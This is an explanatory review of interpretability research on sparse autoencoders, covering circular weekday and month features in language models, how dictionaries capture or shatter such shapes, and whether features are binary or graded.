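SAEs can help find features with several dimensions, even though each latent has only one direction. If an SAE had just two directions for a circular feature, both would have to be active on most inputs, which the sparsity penalty discourages. A large SAE should instead learn many directions spread over the plane, each close to its neighbours. Groups of similar directions are therefore places to look for such features.

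The researchers began the search by clustering the dictionary's directions according to their cosine similarity. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activation vectors from that cluster's latents alone and dropped the inputs on which none of those latents fired. They then examined the resulting points by eye and with the two scores.

In GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, the researchers sorted about 25,000 latents from one layer into 1,000 clusters and looked through roughly half of them. In one cluster, the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order. Two other clusters showed the same pattern for the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century. When the researchers ranked all 1,000 clusters by a combination of the two scores, the cluster for days came 9th, the one for years 15th and the one for months 28th. In Mistral 7B, a larger open model, they inspected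 about 2,000 of about 2,700 clusters and again found circles for days and months.

The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the whole cluster was active. The circle's radius changes with this intensity, so the complete shape is closer to a cone, and these features need three dimensions if we count intensity.

The search found few other convincing cases. In Mistral 7B, nothing else looked both interesting and clearly irreducible. Features with several dimensions may be rare, or the search may have missed them, either because most have more than two dimensions, which the scores can't handle, or because the clustering didn't find them. The weekday circle is therefore weak evidence of how common such features are.

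### Does the model calculate with the circle?

A circle would be useful for questions such as "Two days from Monday is", because moving forward in the week is a rotation. Engels and colleagues tested three models on every combination of a weekday with one to seven days, and of a month with one to twelve months:

| Model | Correct weekdays, out of 49 | Correct months, out of 144 |
| --- | --- | --- |
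| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 can't do the arithmetic even though it has the circles. Finding a circle in a model therefore doesn't show that the model uses it to calculate.

For the two larger models, the researchers intervened on the activation vector at the token that names the day. They reduced the vector to its five main axes of variation and fitted a linear map from those axes to a circle, with each day at its own angle. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the vector's position in the circle's plane to Thursday's point and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector with one from a prompt about Thursday, and it usually worked better than replacing the values along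 all five axes. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, once the model had copied the day to the last token of the prompt.

The plane found by SAE clustering also worked, although nobody had fitted it to this task. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the directly fitted circle moved the average log-odds to 2.58 in favour of the substituted answer, or about 13 to 1, and the SAE's plane moved them to 2.01, or about 7 to 1. At layer 6, the circle fitted to layer 8 had practically no effect, while the SAE's plane still gave 2.32. The researchers also moved the point inside and outside the circle, and found that its angle determined which day the model used. An angle depends on both coordinates, so this is good evidence that the model uses the plane's two dimensions together.

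The experiment is weaker evidence about the calculation that follows. Averaging out the rest of the vector shows that the circle can supply the day, but the model may normally also use other parts of the vector. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports strong evidence that a related model, Llama 3.1 8B, answers the weekday questions with ordinary addition. The neurons that add numbers in other tasks also help work out which day is three days after Friday. When the researchers transferred activations from weekday prompts into addition prompts, the answers were four too high, so a sum of 6 became 10. Monday seems to correspond to 5 rather than 1, and the researchers don't claim to understand how the model numbers the days. The two findings are compatible if the model reads the day from the circle and then adds without a rotation.

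Researchers also disagree about whether points between two weekdays mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that the point for "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday, but *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) found no sign that the model uses such shifts.

### Circles from word statistics

As the networks of Prieto and colleagues showed, co-occurrence alone can produce a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive this for word embeddings, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Such a method works from a table with one score for every pair of words:

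M(i, j) ≈ log [P(i, j) / (P(i)·P(j))]

P(i, j) is the probability that the two words occur together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. The score is positive for pairs that occur together more often than they would by chance. Training extracts the main patterns of variation in this table (its eigenvectors), and each pattern supplies one coordinate of the word vectors.

The derivation assumes translation symmetry, meaning the score for two months depends only on the time between them, so January and March have the same score as June and August. For a cycle with this property, the patterns are always sine and cosine waves.

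The four seasons make a small invented example. Suppose each season has a score of 1 with itself, 0.4 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season. Leaving out the coordinate that is the same for all four, the word vectors are:

| Season | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter | 0.71 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.71 | −0.22 |
| Summer | −0.71 | 0 | 0.22 |
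| Autumn | 0 | −0.71 | −0.22 |

The seasons lie on a circle in the right order, although the table of scores records only how often words occur together. They also zigzag slightly in a third dimension. Longer cycles have more of these smaller waves, which Karkada and colleagues call ripples. In their formula for a cycle of many evenly spaced words, whose scores fall off exponentially with distance, the variance of the nth wave is proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ measures how slowly the scores fall off. The circle therefore accounts for at most about 61% of the variance, and the ripples account for the rest. So a cyclic concept that looks two-dimensional in a plot may take up many more dimensions.

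The predicted shapes matched those found in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal representations of large language models. Historical years, which don't repeat in a cycle, form an open curve. The main patterns for US states vary slowly across the map.

Prieto and colleagues suggested testing whether an arrangement comes from co-occurrence by comparing it with the co-occurrence pattern. A further experiment by Karkada and colleagues makes such a test harder to interpret. They deleted every score between two months from the table and still recovered a circle of months in the correct order, leaving out May, which is also an ordinary verb. Other words carry the same information. For example, "ski" occurs more often with December than with August. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

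Mistral 7B can use the circle to identify the day even if the circle comes from word statistics. But the evidence that a model uses two-dimensional features has to come mainly from the interventions.

### Rebuilding a circle from single directions

If the network does store a circle, an SAE has to rebuild it from latents with one direction each. Suppose the circle is of radius 1, and the SAE has n directions evenly spaced around it but may use only one at a time. For a point at an angle θ from the nearest direction, the best activation is cos θ, which leaves an error of sin θ. The error is largest for a point halfway between two directions, where it is sin(π/n), which shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. With eight directions this is 0.38, and with 32 it is 0.10.

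If two latents may be active together, three directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point exactly. Each point lies between two of the directions and is a sum of non-negative multiples of those two. For example, the point halfway between two directions is their sum.

The table compares these dictionaries for points spread evenly over the circle:

| Directions | Active at once | Worst error | Average squared error | Average sum of activations |
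| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | one | 0.38 | 0.050 | 0.97 |
| 32 | one | 0.10 | 0.003 | 1.00 |
| 3 | up to two | 0 | 0 | 1.65 |
| 32 | up to two | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Three directions are the fewest that can describe the plane, but 32 give a lower loss under an L1 penalty. With λ = 0.01, as in the ferry example, the average loss is 0.017 for three directions and 0.010 for 32 with up to two active. Under a top-k rule that allows two active directions for the circle, the extra directions don't reduce the error. But if other features could use those places, having 32 directions with one active leaves a place free and adds a small error.

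Engels and colleagues saw both kinds of solution when they trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on an artificial circle. An SAE with two latents used both on every input, and its constant vector shifted the circle so that neither latent needed a negative activation. An SAE with ten latents spread the latents' directions around the circle and used only some of them for each point. No starting angle is better than another, so separate training runs may well end up with different directions.

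The labels of such latents can be misleading. A researcher who found one latent near each day of the week might conclude that the network has seven separate day features. Steering with them would produce odd results. For example, adding the "Wednesday" direction at full strength to the point for Monday gives a point exactly in the direction of Tuesday but outside the circle, 1.25 from the centre. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this kind of mismatch explains why steering with individual latents often works poorly.

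### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues extend the usual decomposition from directions to manifolds, the curved shapes on which a concept's representations lie. In their model, an activation vector is a sum of points, one from each manifold that is active:

x = f1(m1) + f2(m2) + …

Here m1 is a position on the first active manifold, such as "Monday" on the weekday circle, and f1 maps it into activation space. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the sum reduces to the ordinary sum, with one direction and one amount per feature. The researchers use this model because it is precise and don't claim that networks satisfy it.

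They distinguish several ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents, no larger than the embedding dimension, reconstructs every point on it. In tiling, different latents cover different regions. Tiling is called shattering if each region has its own latent and hardly any of them fire together, as with one direction out of 32, and dilution if several overlapping latents fire at each point and the whole group is much larger than the embedding dimension.

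Their theorem gives conditions for capture. Suppose a manifold lies in a k-dimensional subspace, the dictionary contains k directions that span that subspace, and any two directions in the dictionary overlap by less than 1/(2k − 1). If the SAE reconstructs the manifold with a small error, those k directions alone also reconstruct it, with an error of the same order.

These conditions are hard to meet. For a circle, k is 2, so every overlap must be below one third. Neighbours among 32 directions overlap by 0.98, and even directions 120 degrees apart overlap by 0.5 if we ignore the sign. The theorem also assumes that training has found the compact group, and it applies to an idealised search over the dictionary, a form of matching pursuit, rather than to a trained encoder. It shows that single directions can capture a manifold, but gives no reason to expect that training will produce such a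 dictionary.

To see what training actually produces, the researchers built a test with known answers. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each test vector was the sum of points from four of the shapes, with almost no noise. They trained top-k SAEs with 512 latents and k from 3 to 25. To measure how well an SAE captured a shape, they picked the few latents whose directions best matched it and checked how much of the shape's variance those latents reconstructed.

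Capture was best at a k of about 4. With fewer active latents, unrelated shapes had to share them, and with more, redundant latents split each shape between them. The best value is surprisingly low, because four shapes together have about ten embedding dimensions on average. The test was also easy in one respect, because the shapes weren't in superposition by the paper's own definition. The embedding dimensions of all 48 shapes add up to 126, just under the 128 available.

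In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found curved arrangements for colours, years and weekdays, and roughly straight ones for age and temperature. They trained five types of SAE on one layer, with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents. No type achieved compact capture. As they allowed more latents per manifold, the share of variance explained kept rising, and it levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the embedding dimension, as expected under dilution. Some latents fired on every year with the same last digit, while others responded to particular decades. For weekdays, each of the main latents covered the region around one day.

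The SAEs rebuild the activation vectors fairly well, so they preserve the shape, but no single latent reveals it. A list of labelled latents would contain "years ending in 7" and "the 1920s" without showing that both belong to one curve.

### Finding which latents belong together

To recover the curve, we have to know which latents to combine. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues object that this can fail whether or not the SAE has captured the manifold, because latents that belong together can have dissimilar directions. The few directions that capture a plane may be perpendicular, and those that tile a circle point opposite ways on opposite sides.

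They look instead at which latents fire together, using the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Let si be 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is silent. The model assigns each pattern of activity a probability:

p(s) is proportional to exp(sum of Jij·si·sj over all pairs + sum of hi·si)

The number hi accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jij measures the direct link between latents i and j. It is zero if, given the state of all the other latents, knowing whether one of the two fires doesn't help predict whether the other does. If "ferry" and "ticket" tend to fire together only because each tends to fire with "harbour", their coupling is zero even though they are correlated.

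The sign of the couplings shows how the SAE represents a manifold. In capture, the latents fire together, so the couplings are positive. In shattering, the other latents stay inactive when one fires, so the couplings are negative. In dilution, the signs are mixed. Strong couplings of either sign therefore suggest that latents belong to the same group.

The researchers compared five measures on nine latents, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does, separated the groups most clearly. The similarity between the latents' directions did not separate them. The test is small and may underrate the clustering method used by Engels and colleagues, which can link opposite sides of a circle through the directions in between. With only three latents per concept, most of those in-between directions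 are missing.

When applied to a whole dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. It also found an arrangement nobody had described, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues still call the approach a workaround, because dilution blurs the couplings it depends on. The method also can't fully separate dimension from dependence. "Ferry" and "harbour" may have a strong direct coupling because the words often appear together, and we can't tell from the couplings alone whether they are two features or parts of one.

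### What each encoder presupposes

The type of SAE affects how it divides up a shape. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out the region of activation space in which a latent can fire. For a latent to respond to only one concept, this region must contain that concept and exclude the others.

With a ReLU, latent i fires wherever ei·x + bi is positive, which is the region on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU latents also fire on one side of a flat boundary. These encoders can therefore give each concept its own latent only if a flat boundary can separate that concept from all the others. The seven days of the week on a circle meet this condition. If the circle has radius 1 and Monday is at (1, 0), a latent that computes the first coordinate minus 0.8 fires only on Monday. But if the network put the general word "day" at the centre of the circle, with no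 other coordinate to set it apart, any latent that fired there would also fire on at least three of the seven days.

Under a top-k rule, a latent fires only if its value is among the k largest. The region of inputs that activate it therefore depends on the other latents, and forms a kind of pyramid with its tip at the origin. This suits concepts that differ in angle. But every input activates the same number of latents, so using the rule also means assuming that all concepts have the same dimension.

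Hindupur and colleagues tested both predictions on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but at most 0.5 on one that it couldn't. The second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. Top-k SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. The other types of SAE used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters.

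The researchers then designed SpaDE, an encoder that does not assume flat boundaries or equal dimensions. It gives each latent a point in activation space instead of an encoder direction. A latent fires more strongly the closer an input is to its point, and the activations on each input add up to one. In two dimensions, SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters. It also had the most specific latents on a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and on a vision model that processed images from ten classes.

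Points cause a different problem when several concepts are present at once. If a network adds a weekday to a temperature, the activation vectors lie near points such as "cold Monday" and "hot Thursday", and a dictionary of points learns these combinations. Bhalla and colleagues prove that if the two concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces and the temperature part always has a length of at least δ, every point the dictionary learns is at least about δ away from the weekday circle. So no selection of points isolates the weekday, whereas a selection of directions can, because their contributions add. On Llama 3.1 8B, SpaDE also explained only about 62% of the variance, compared with roughly 85% or more for the other types. Hindupur and colleagues had mainly tested SpaDE on concepts that exclude one another, where combinations don't arise.

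## Are features on or off, or do they come in degrees?

An ordinary SAE gives each active latent a strength, but users often keep only the list of latents that fired. This loses nothing if the strength carries no information beyond the fact that the latent fired. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) takes a strict test of this from earlier work. If we replace one active value of a unit with any other active value it normally takes, the network should perform just as well. A cruder test is to force the activations to two values and measure what gets worse.

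### Latents as yes-or-no detectors

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025), an example from economics, treats SAE latents as on or off when analysing open-ended survey answers. A language model reads each answer, and the method pools each latent's activations over the whole text, then records 1 if the result is above zero and 0 otherwise. Each answer becomes a yes-or-no list of roughly 10,000 concepts. In an experiment that gave some participants extra information, a researcher can then test whether the information made people more likely to mention each concept.

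A threshold at zero counts the weakest activation the same as the strongest. Suppose a latent fires at strength 5 on 100 answers about politics, and at 0.2 on 300 answers that contain only an official-sounding name. The method counts the concept as present in all 400. Carlson has a language model write the label from answers in which the latent is present, often strongly, so the label might well be "mentions of politics", which fits only 100 of the 400. He also scores each label on held-out answers. A low score would suggest that the label is poor, but the count would still mix the two groups.

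Some of the experiments described earlier make the same simplification. Bolik and colleagues counted a latent as lost when it stopped firing, no matter how weakly it had fired before. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents using an Ising model, which records only whether each latent is active.

Weak and strong activations of the same latent can mean different things. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) describe a latent from SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. In the top 70% of its activation range, it fired inside explanatory text in Python code. At lower activations, it fired in many contexts unrelated to code. Quirke and colleagues say that many latents can be interpreted only when strongly active, while evaluations often focus on those strong activations.

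Weak activations could be interference from other features, in which case a higher threshold would remove them with little loss. They could also carry information that the decoder needs. Quirke and colleagues worried about the second possibility, because an SAE could then look interpretable while part of its content went unnoticed in the exact activation strengths.

### Forcing every activation to 0 or 1

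Quirke and colleagues extended the top-k rule by setting every positive activation to 1 after the encoder has chosen its k latents. The decoder then adds the same vector each time a given latent fires. This makes training harder, because a step function has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot train through it. During training, they so used the step function to compute the output and the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve to compute the updates.

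They applied this to SAEs and to transcoders, which they used for most of the results. A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it predicts a network component's output from that component's input, rather than reconstructing the input. Their transcoders also had a direct linear connection from input to output.

When they replaced the original component with these models, the binary versions damaged the language model's next-token predictions more than the continuous ones did. To measure interpretability, they had a language model write a description of each latent, then use it to predict where the latent fires. On SmolLM2-135M, the binary latents scored at least as well as the continuous ones when every latent counted equally, but they lost this advantage and often scored lower when latents were weighted by how often they fire.

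The difference comes from a few very frequent latents. One binary latent fired on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, whereas no continuous latent in the same layer fired on more than 10%. A few latents like this have a large effect on the weighted average. If 99 latents each fire on one token in a thousand and another fires on half of all tokens, that one accounts for more than 80% of all firings. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once held in weak activations had moved into these frequent latents.

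The result was different on a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B. The binary transcoder scored 0.80 against 0.66 on one of the two tests even with frequency weighting, and 0.70 against 0.67 on the other. This was a single training run, so it doesn't overturn the result from the smaller model, which is based on three trained copies of each version. But it leaves open whether binary activations inevitably produce frequent, meaningless latents.

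High scores can also overstate how well a description fits a latent. One binary latent with a perfect score had the description "the verb 'search' or its variants", but it failed to fire on several uses of "search" in the passages that activated it. The test didn't detect this because it compared those passages with random text, which seldom contains the word. Making activations binary removes variation in strength, but a latent can still fail to fire where its description applies.

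Quirke and colleagues suggest dictionaries that mix binary and continuous latents, since concepts differ in which kind suits them. They don't recommend binary sparse coding for most purposes, but it looked promising for one, predicting labelled concepts from a few latents. After further training of both kinds, a few binary latents did this better than a few continuous ones in three of the four layers tested.

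### What several binary latents can do together

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a step function but doesn't fix the number of active latents. It adds a penalty based on entropy, a measure of how much information the latents carry across a batch of inputs. The penalty is small for latents that are rarely active. The method also penalises pairs of latents that vary together, so it favours independent latents as well as binary ones.

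They compared it with several other methods on two versions of the Llama 3.2 language model. The table gives the reconstruction error and the average interpretability score for the two most relevant baselines. For the score, a language model described what the tokens that activate a latent have in common, then judged whether new tokens fit the description.

| Model and layer | Error: ReLU SAE | Error: top-k SAE | Error: binary | Score: ReLU SAE | Score: top-k SAE | Score: binary |
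| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B, layer 5 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 1B, layer 9 | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 1B, layer 11 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 1B, layer 14 | 0.00003 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 3B, layer 20 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

Cho and colleagues report no significant difference in reconstruction, which is fair for the comparison with top-k SAEs but not with ReLU SAEs. The top-k SAEs' errors were at least half as large as the binary version's, and usually closer. The ReLU SAEs' errors were less than a tenth of the binary version's in three of the five settings, but the ReLU SAEs were also the hardest of the three to interpret.

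The binary method had more active latents than any other method in four of the five settings, but its average score was below the top-k SAE's in all five. Cho and colleagues attribute the lower scores to complex features that are hard to describe in words, and report that the binary method scores higher once they remove some of the low-scoring latents. Removing low scores raises any average, though, so this result is weak evidence about the typical binary latent.

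The larger number of latents may be a sign that the network's features are graded. A binary dictionary can represent a graded quantity only by dividing it into discrete levels. Suppose a feature varies evenly between 0 and 1 along one direction. A constant and one binary latent can give two levels, 0.25 and 0.75, which capture 75% of the variance. Adding a second binary latent that contributes half as much as the first gives four levels, which capture 94%. A researcher would then find two latents where the network has one feature, and neither latent would have a simple label.

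Cho and colleagues tested a version that allows for this. It gives each latent several binary digits and combines them into one number before decoding, so a latent with two digits can have strength 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. In layer 11 of the smaller model, the reconstruction error fell from 0.011 with one digit to 0.0077 with two and 0.0066 with four. The number of active latents fell from 5,464 to 2,841, and the interpretability score rose slightly. The dictionary had the same number of directions throughout, so the extra levels must have captured something that on-or-off activations missed.

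Cho and colleagues' interpretability test also needed a measure of strength, because it selects the latents most strongly active on each token. Binary latents don't have one, so the team calculated a substitute from how unusual it was for each latent to be in its current state.

### Binarising a circuit

We can't tell from reconstruction error whether the network itself uses the strengths. Gao and colleagues studied this in transformers trained on Python code with most of the weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had few enough connections to trace. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they cut the network down to the smallest circuit that could still do the task.

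They then put a step function at every node of the circuit, where a node is a single neuron or a single channel that a layer reads or writes. The step function replaced the node's original activation with the nearer of two values, which could be any two numbers for each node. They introduced the steps gradually during further training and measured how much worse the circuit did at its task.

Many circuits could still do their tasks after being binarised, but the results varied widely. Larger networks with the same number of non-zero weights were generally easier to binarise. Networks of the same size were also easier to binarise when they had more non-zero weights, possibly because a node with few connections has to pass more information through each of them. However, the circuits in networks with more non-zero weights were larger and harder to follow.

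The researchers could not binarise some nodes, even though they understood them. One node took three values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. Others, mainly in the attention heads, had values that increased steadily through the text, which made the head attend more to recent tokens. These nodes are easy to explain, but the explanation has to include their values. Gao and colleagues conclude that their models meet the strict standard, under which all active values are interchangeable, only on some tasks.

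### Contrasts with two poles

The circuit for closing strings shows another way a node can take more than two values. One channel is positive after an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive after a double quotation mark and negative after a single one. An attention head uses the first channel to find the opening mark and copies the second channel's value to the end of the string. There, a double closing mark is more likely if the value is positive, and a single one if it is negative.

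An ordinary SAE can't represent such a contrast with one latent, because ReLU removes negative activations. It could use two latents that point in opposite directions. If every input has one mark or the other, it could also use one latent and change the constant vector c:

| Dictionary | Double mark | Single mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two latents, d and −d, with c = 0 | d active at 1 | −d active at 1 |
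| One latent, d, with c = −d | d active at 2 | nothing active |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation vector exactly. The L1 penalty is the same if the two marks are equally common, and lower for the second dictionary if single marks are more common. The second also needs fewer active latents. Training may therefore turn a contrast between two equal poles into the presence or absence of one of them. A researcher who read the labels would then find "double quotation mark" but no label for the single quotation mark.

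An SAE that allows negative activations avoids this. Gao and colleagues used such an encoder to connect a sparse model to an ordinary dense one. It keeps the activations with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. They note that each connection is in effect an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's channels. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then set the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it would have for a single mark. Translating this change into the dense model steeply raised the probability of a single closing mark.

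Signed latents also have a drawback, because they can present two separate features as the two ends of one scale. In the toy model of superposition, training often stored two mutually exclusive features in opposite directions to save space, even when they were otherwise unrelated. We can't tell from the geometry whether two opposite directions represent one feature or two, since subtracting d and adding −d are the same operation. We have to look at how later layers use the value. In the string circuit, the attention head copies a single signed number, which supports treating the contrast as one feature.

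Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims*, a study from Amazon Web Services, treats every entry of an activation vector as a switch whose sign encodes the content and whose size encodes the confidence. A feature is then a set of entries whose signs form a consistent pattern for a category, such as animals. The method detects a feature by counting how many signs match that pattern. In four language models, this separated tokens in 175 categories from the rest of the vocabulary very accurately. Reversing a category's signs while the model ran also suppressed the concept.

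Nalagatla replaced every entry of the final activation vector with +1 or −1 and used the result to predict the next token, on 200 prompts per model. The original model's first choice remained first in 38 to 63% of cases, depending on the model, and was among the top five in 60 to 93%. When the signs were shuffled at random, it was never among the top 100.

These results don't show that the network uses a binary code. If the entries of a vector are normally distributed around zero, the vector of their signs has a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original, so keeping only the signs should preserve many predictions even if the sizes matter. The sizes clearly did matter here. When Nalagatla used the signs of only the 800 largest entries, the first choice was right more often in all four models, so size at least indicates which signs are worth using. The study also tested raw entries, which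 are always positive or negative, so it doesn't establish whether the features SAEs are meant to find, which are absent from most inputs, have a meaningful strength when present.

### When strength carries the content

In most of these cases, we could think of a feature's strength as confidence, or as noise around a yes-or-no signal. But in some networks, the strength determines what is represented.

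Gao and colleagues found a feature that comes in degrees in the circuit that determines whether a model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and writes the result to a single channel. A second head compares this value with a threshold, and the model closes two brackets if the value is above it. For example, two opening brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.10, and one gives 0.05, so a threshold of 0.07 would separate the two cases.

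If this account is right, the model should make mistakes on longer lists, because two brackets in 40 tokens also average 0.05. Gao and colleagues tested this and found that the model closed long nested lists with a single bracket. The errors closely tracked the channel's strength. Unmatched brackets in a comment before the list caused the opposite error, and the model closed a flat list twice. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so this use of strength may not be unique to sparse networks. Someone who thought of the channel as a detector for nested lists would not have predicted either error.

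In a more extreme case, Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of tokens. These networks read one token at a time and keep a running summary in a single vector. The smallest networks stored the token at each position at a different order of magnitude. Larger networks stored the tokens linearly, with separate directions for each position.

In a simplified version with two tokens, A and B, each token has one direction, and the first, second and third positions have strengths 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A then becomes 1.01 of A's direction plus 0.1 of B's, while B, A, A becomes 0.11 of A's plus 1 of B's. Both directions are active in both sequences, so a list of active latents would be the same for both. The network can decode a sequence by finding the strongest token, subtracting its contribution at that position, and repeating.

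A linear probe doesn't recover the second token either. The table lists all eight sequences by the amount of A's direction they contain:

| Sequence | Amount of A | Second token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B, B, B | 0 | B |
| B, B, A | 0.01 | B |
| B, A, B | 0.10 | A |
| B, A, A | 0.11 | A |
| A, B, B | 1.00 | B |
| A, B, A | 1.01 | B |
| A, A, B | 1.10 | A |
| A, A, A | 1.11 | A |

The amounts of A and B always add up to 1.11, so a linear probe can only apply one cut-off to this list, and the best one gets six of the eight right. The amounts fully determine the second token, but no direction represents "the second token is A". Csordás and colleagues presented their networks as a counterexample to the strong claim that all features are directions. The networks were small and trained on one narrow task, so they show that gradient descent can find such a code, but not that large language models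 rely on one.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

The circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found among SAE latents looks like a graded representation, because points can lie between the days. Researchers disagree about whether those points represent anything in the model.

Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) drew a smooth closed curve through a model's average activation vectors for the seven days of the week. They then moved the model's activation vector along the curve on prompts such as "What day is two days after Monday?" As the vector moved from one day towards the next, the probabilities of the answers shifted smoothly, as we would expect if the curve represented a continuous quantity.

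*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) uses the same kind of curve but comes to a different conclusion. The researchers worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. In prompts such as "On Monday, she missed her train," they moved the day token's activation vector at layer 2 of 32 round the curve in equal steps and recorded the effect at the end of the sentence. Steps near a day had very little effect, while steps between days had a large one, so the model's behaviour went round the week in seven jumps.

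They also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects layer 28. In Llama, changes along the curve had 3.7 times as much effect between the days as at the days, compared with 6.7 times in Mistral 7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. Regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel. But averaged over all directions of change, the ratio was only 1.12 in Llama and 1.30 in Mistral, and there was practically no difference in GPT-2 XL.

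Earlier work had found that small changes to activation vectors produced by real text often have little effect. The seven regions of low sensitivity therefore suggest that the model normally uses seven states and nothing in between. The pattern weakened but remained when the researchers excluded the names of the days from the output, so competition between those names as possible next words doesn't fully explain it.

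### Why layers 2 and 28 give different pictures

Little computation remains after layer 28, so moving the activation vector steadily there changes the scores of the possible answers fairly steadily, whatever the earlier layers were doing. After layer 2, many layers can still enlarge some differences and shrink others.

A made-up rule shows how quickly this can turn a smooth movement into a step. Let t be the position between Monday (0) and Tuesday (1), and suppose each layer replaces t with 3t² − 2t³, which pulls every point towards the nearer day:

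| Position at the start | After one layer | After two layers | After three layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The middle 40% of the path now covers 92% of the distance between the days. If we steered after the third layer instead, we would see no step. In Llama, too, the contrast between the days and the gaps grew from layer to layer.

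The two experiments differ in which token they steer as well as in depth. On the question prompts, the researchers compared steering the word "Monday" at layer 2 with steering the last token, where the model gives its answer, at layer 28. They couldn't have changed only the layer, because steering the weekday token gave the right answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 but never by layer 22, while steering the last token never worked before layer 18. The early curve therefore probably describes the day the model has read, and the late curve the answer it is about to give. Both findings can be correct, but the smooth one is weaker evidence of how the model represents a day.

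### Time of day, doubt and ordinary text

If the gaps between days meant something, they would most obviously represent the time of day, with late Monday lying towards Tuesday. Engels and colleagues had seen small shifts of this kind. *Spokes, not a Ring* tested for such shifts using sentences of the form "It was [time] on [day]", with 22 clock times.

The shifts went in the expected direction but never exceeded 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the angle changed evenly through the week, two times twelve hours apart would differ by about 26 degrees. The plane of the circle contained only 0.2% of the variation between clock times.

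The model does represent the time of day, but in other directions. The researchers confirmed this with prompts that the model has to complete with an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Steering halfway along the curve to the next or previous day moved the predicted hour by about a minute. A change of the same size along the direction that separates early from late times moved it 1.1 hours later, and the reverse change moved it 1.8 hours earlier.

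Doubt about the day was another candidate. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation vector at the full stop stayed close to the direction of one of the two days and moved towards the centre, rather than round the circle, as the balance began to shift towards the other. Its distance from the centre was 21 to 27% smaller when the sentence favoured neither day than when it was certain about one. As the balance shifted further, most of the vectors were close to the other day's direction, and they were further from the centre the more certain the sentence was. For neighbouring days, the two groups were too close together to separate cleanly.

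So the identity of the day seems to be discrete here, while the strength is graded and tracks how much certainty the text expresses. Treating the feature as simply on or off would identify the day correctly but lose the degree of certainty.

Ordinary text supports the same picture, but only after correcting for context. The researchers collected 49,678 web excerpts that end in the name of a day. In the plane of the circle, the vectors for any one day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 times the radius apart. The researchers then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other days in turn and subtracted the average vector of the seven versions, which removes whatever the context adds to all seven days alike. The spread fell to 0.23, and the vectors formed seven separate clusters.

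If some contexts had rotated the whole circle, putting their "Monday" partway to Tuesday, the rotation would still have been visible after the subtraction. So context mostly shifts the seven days together.

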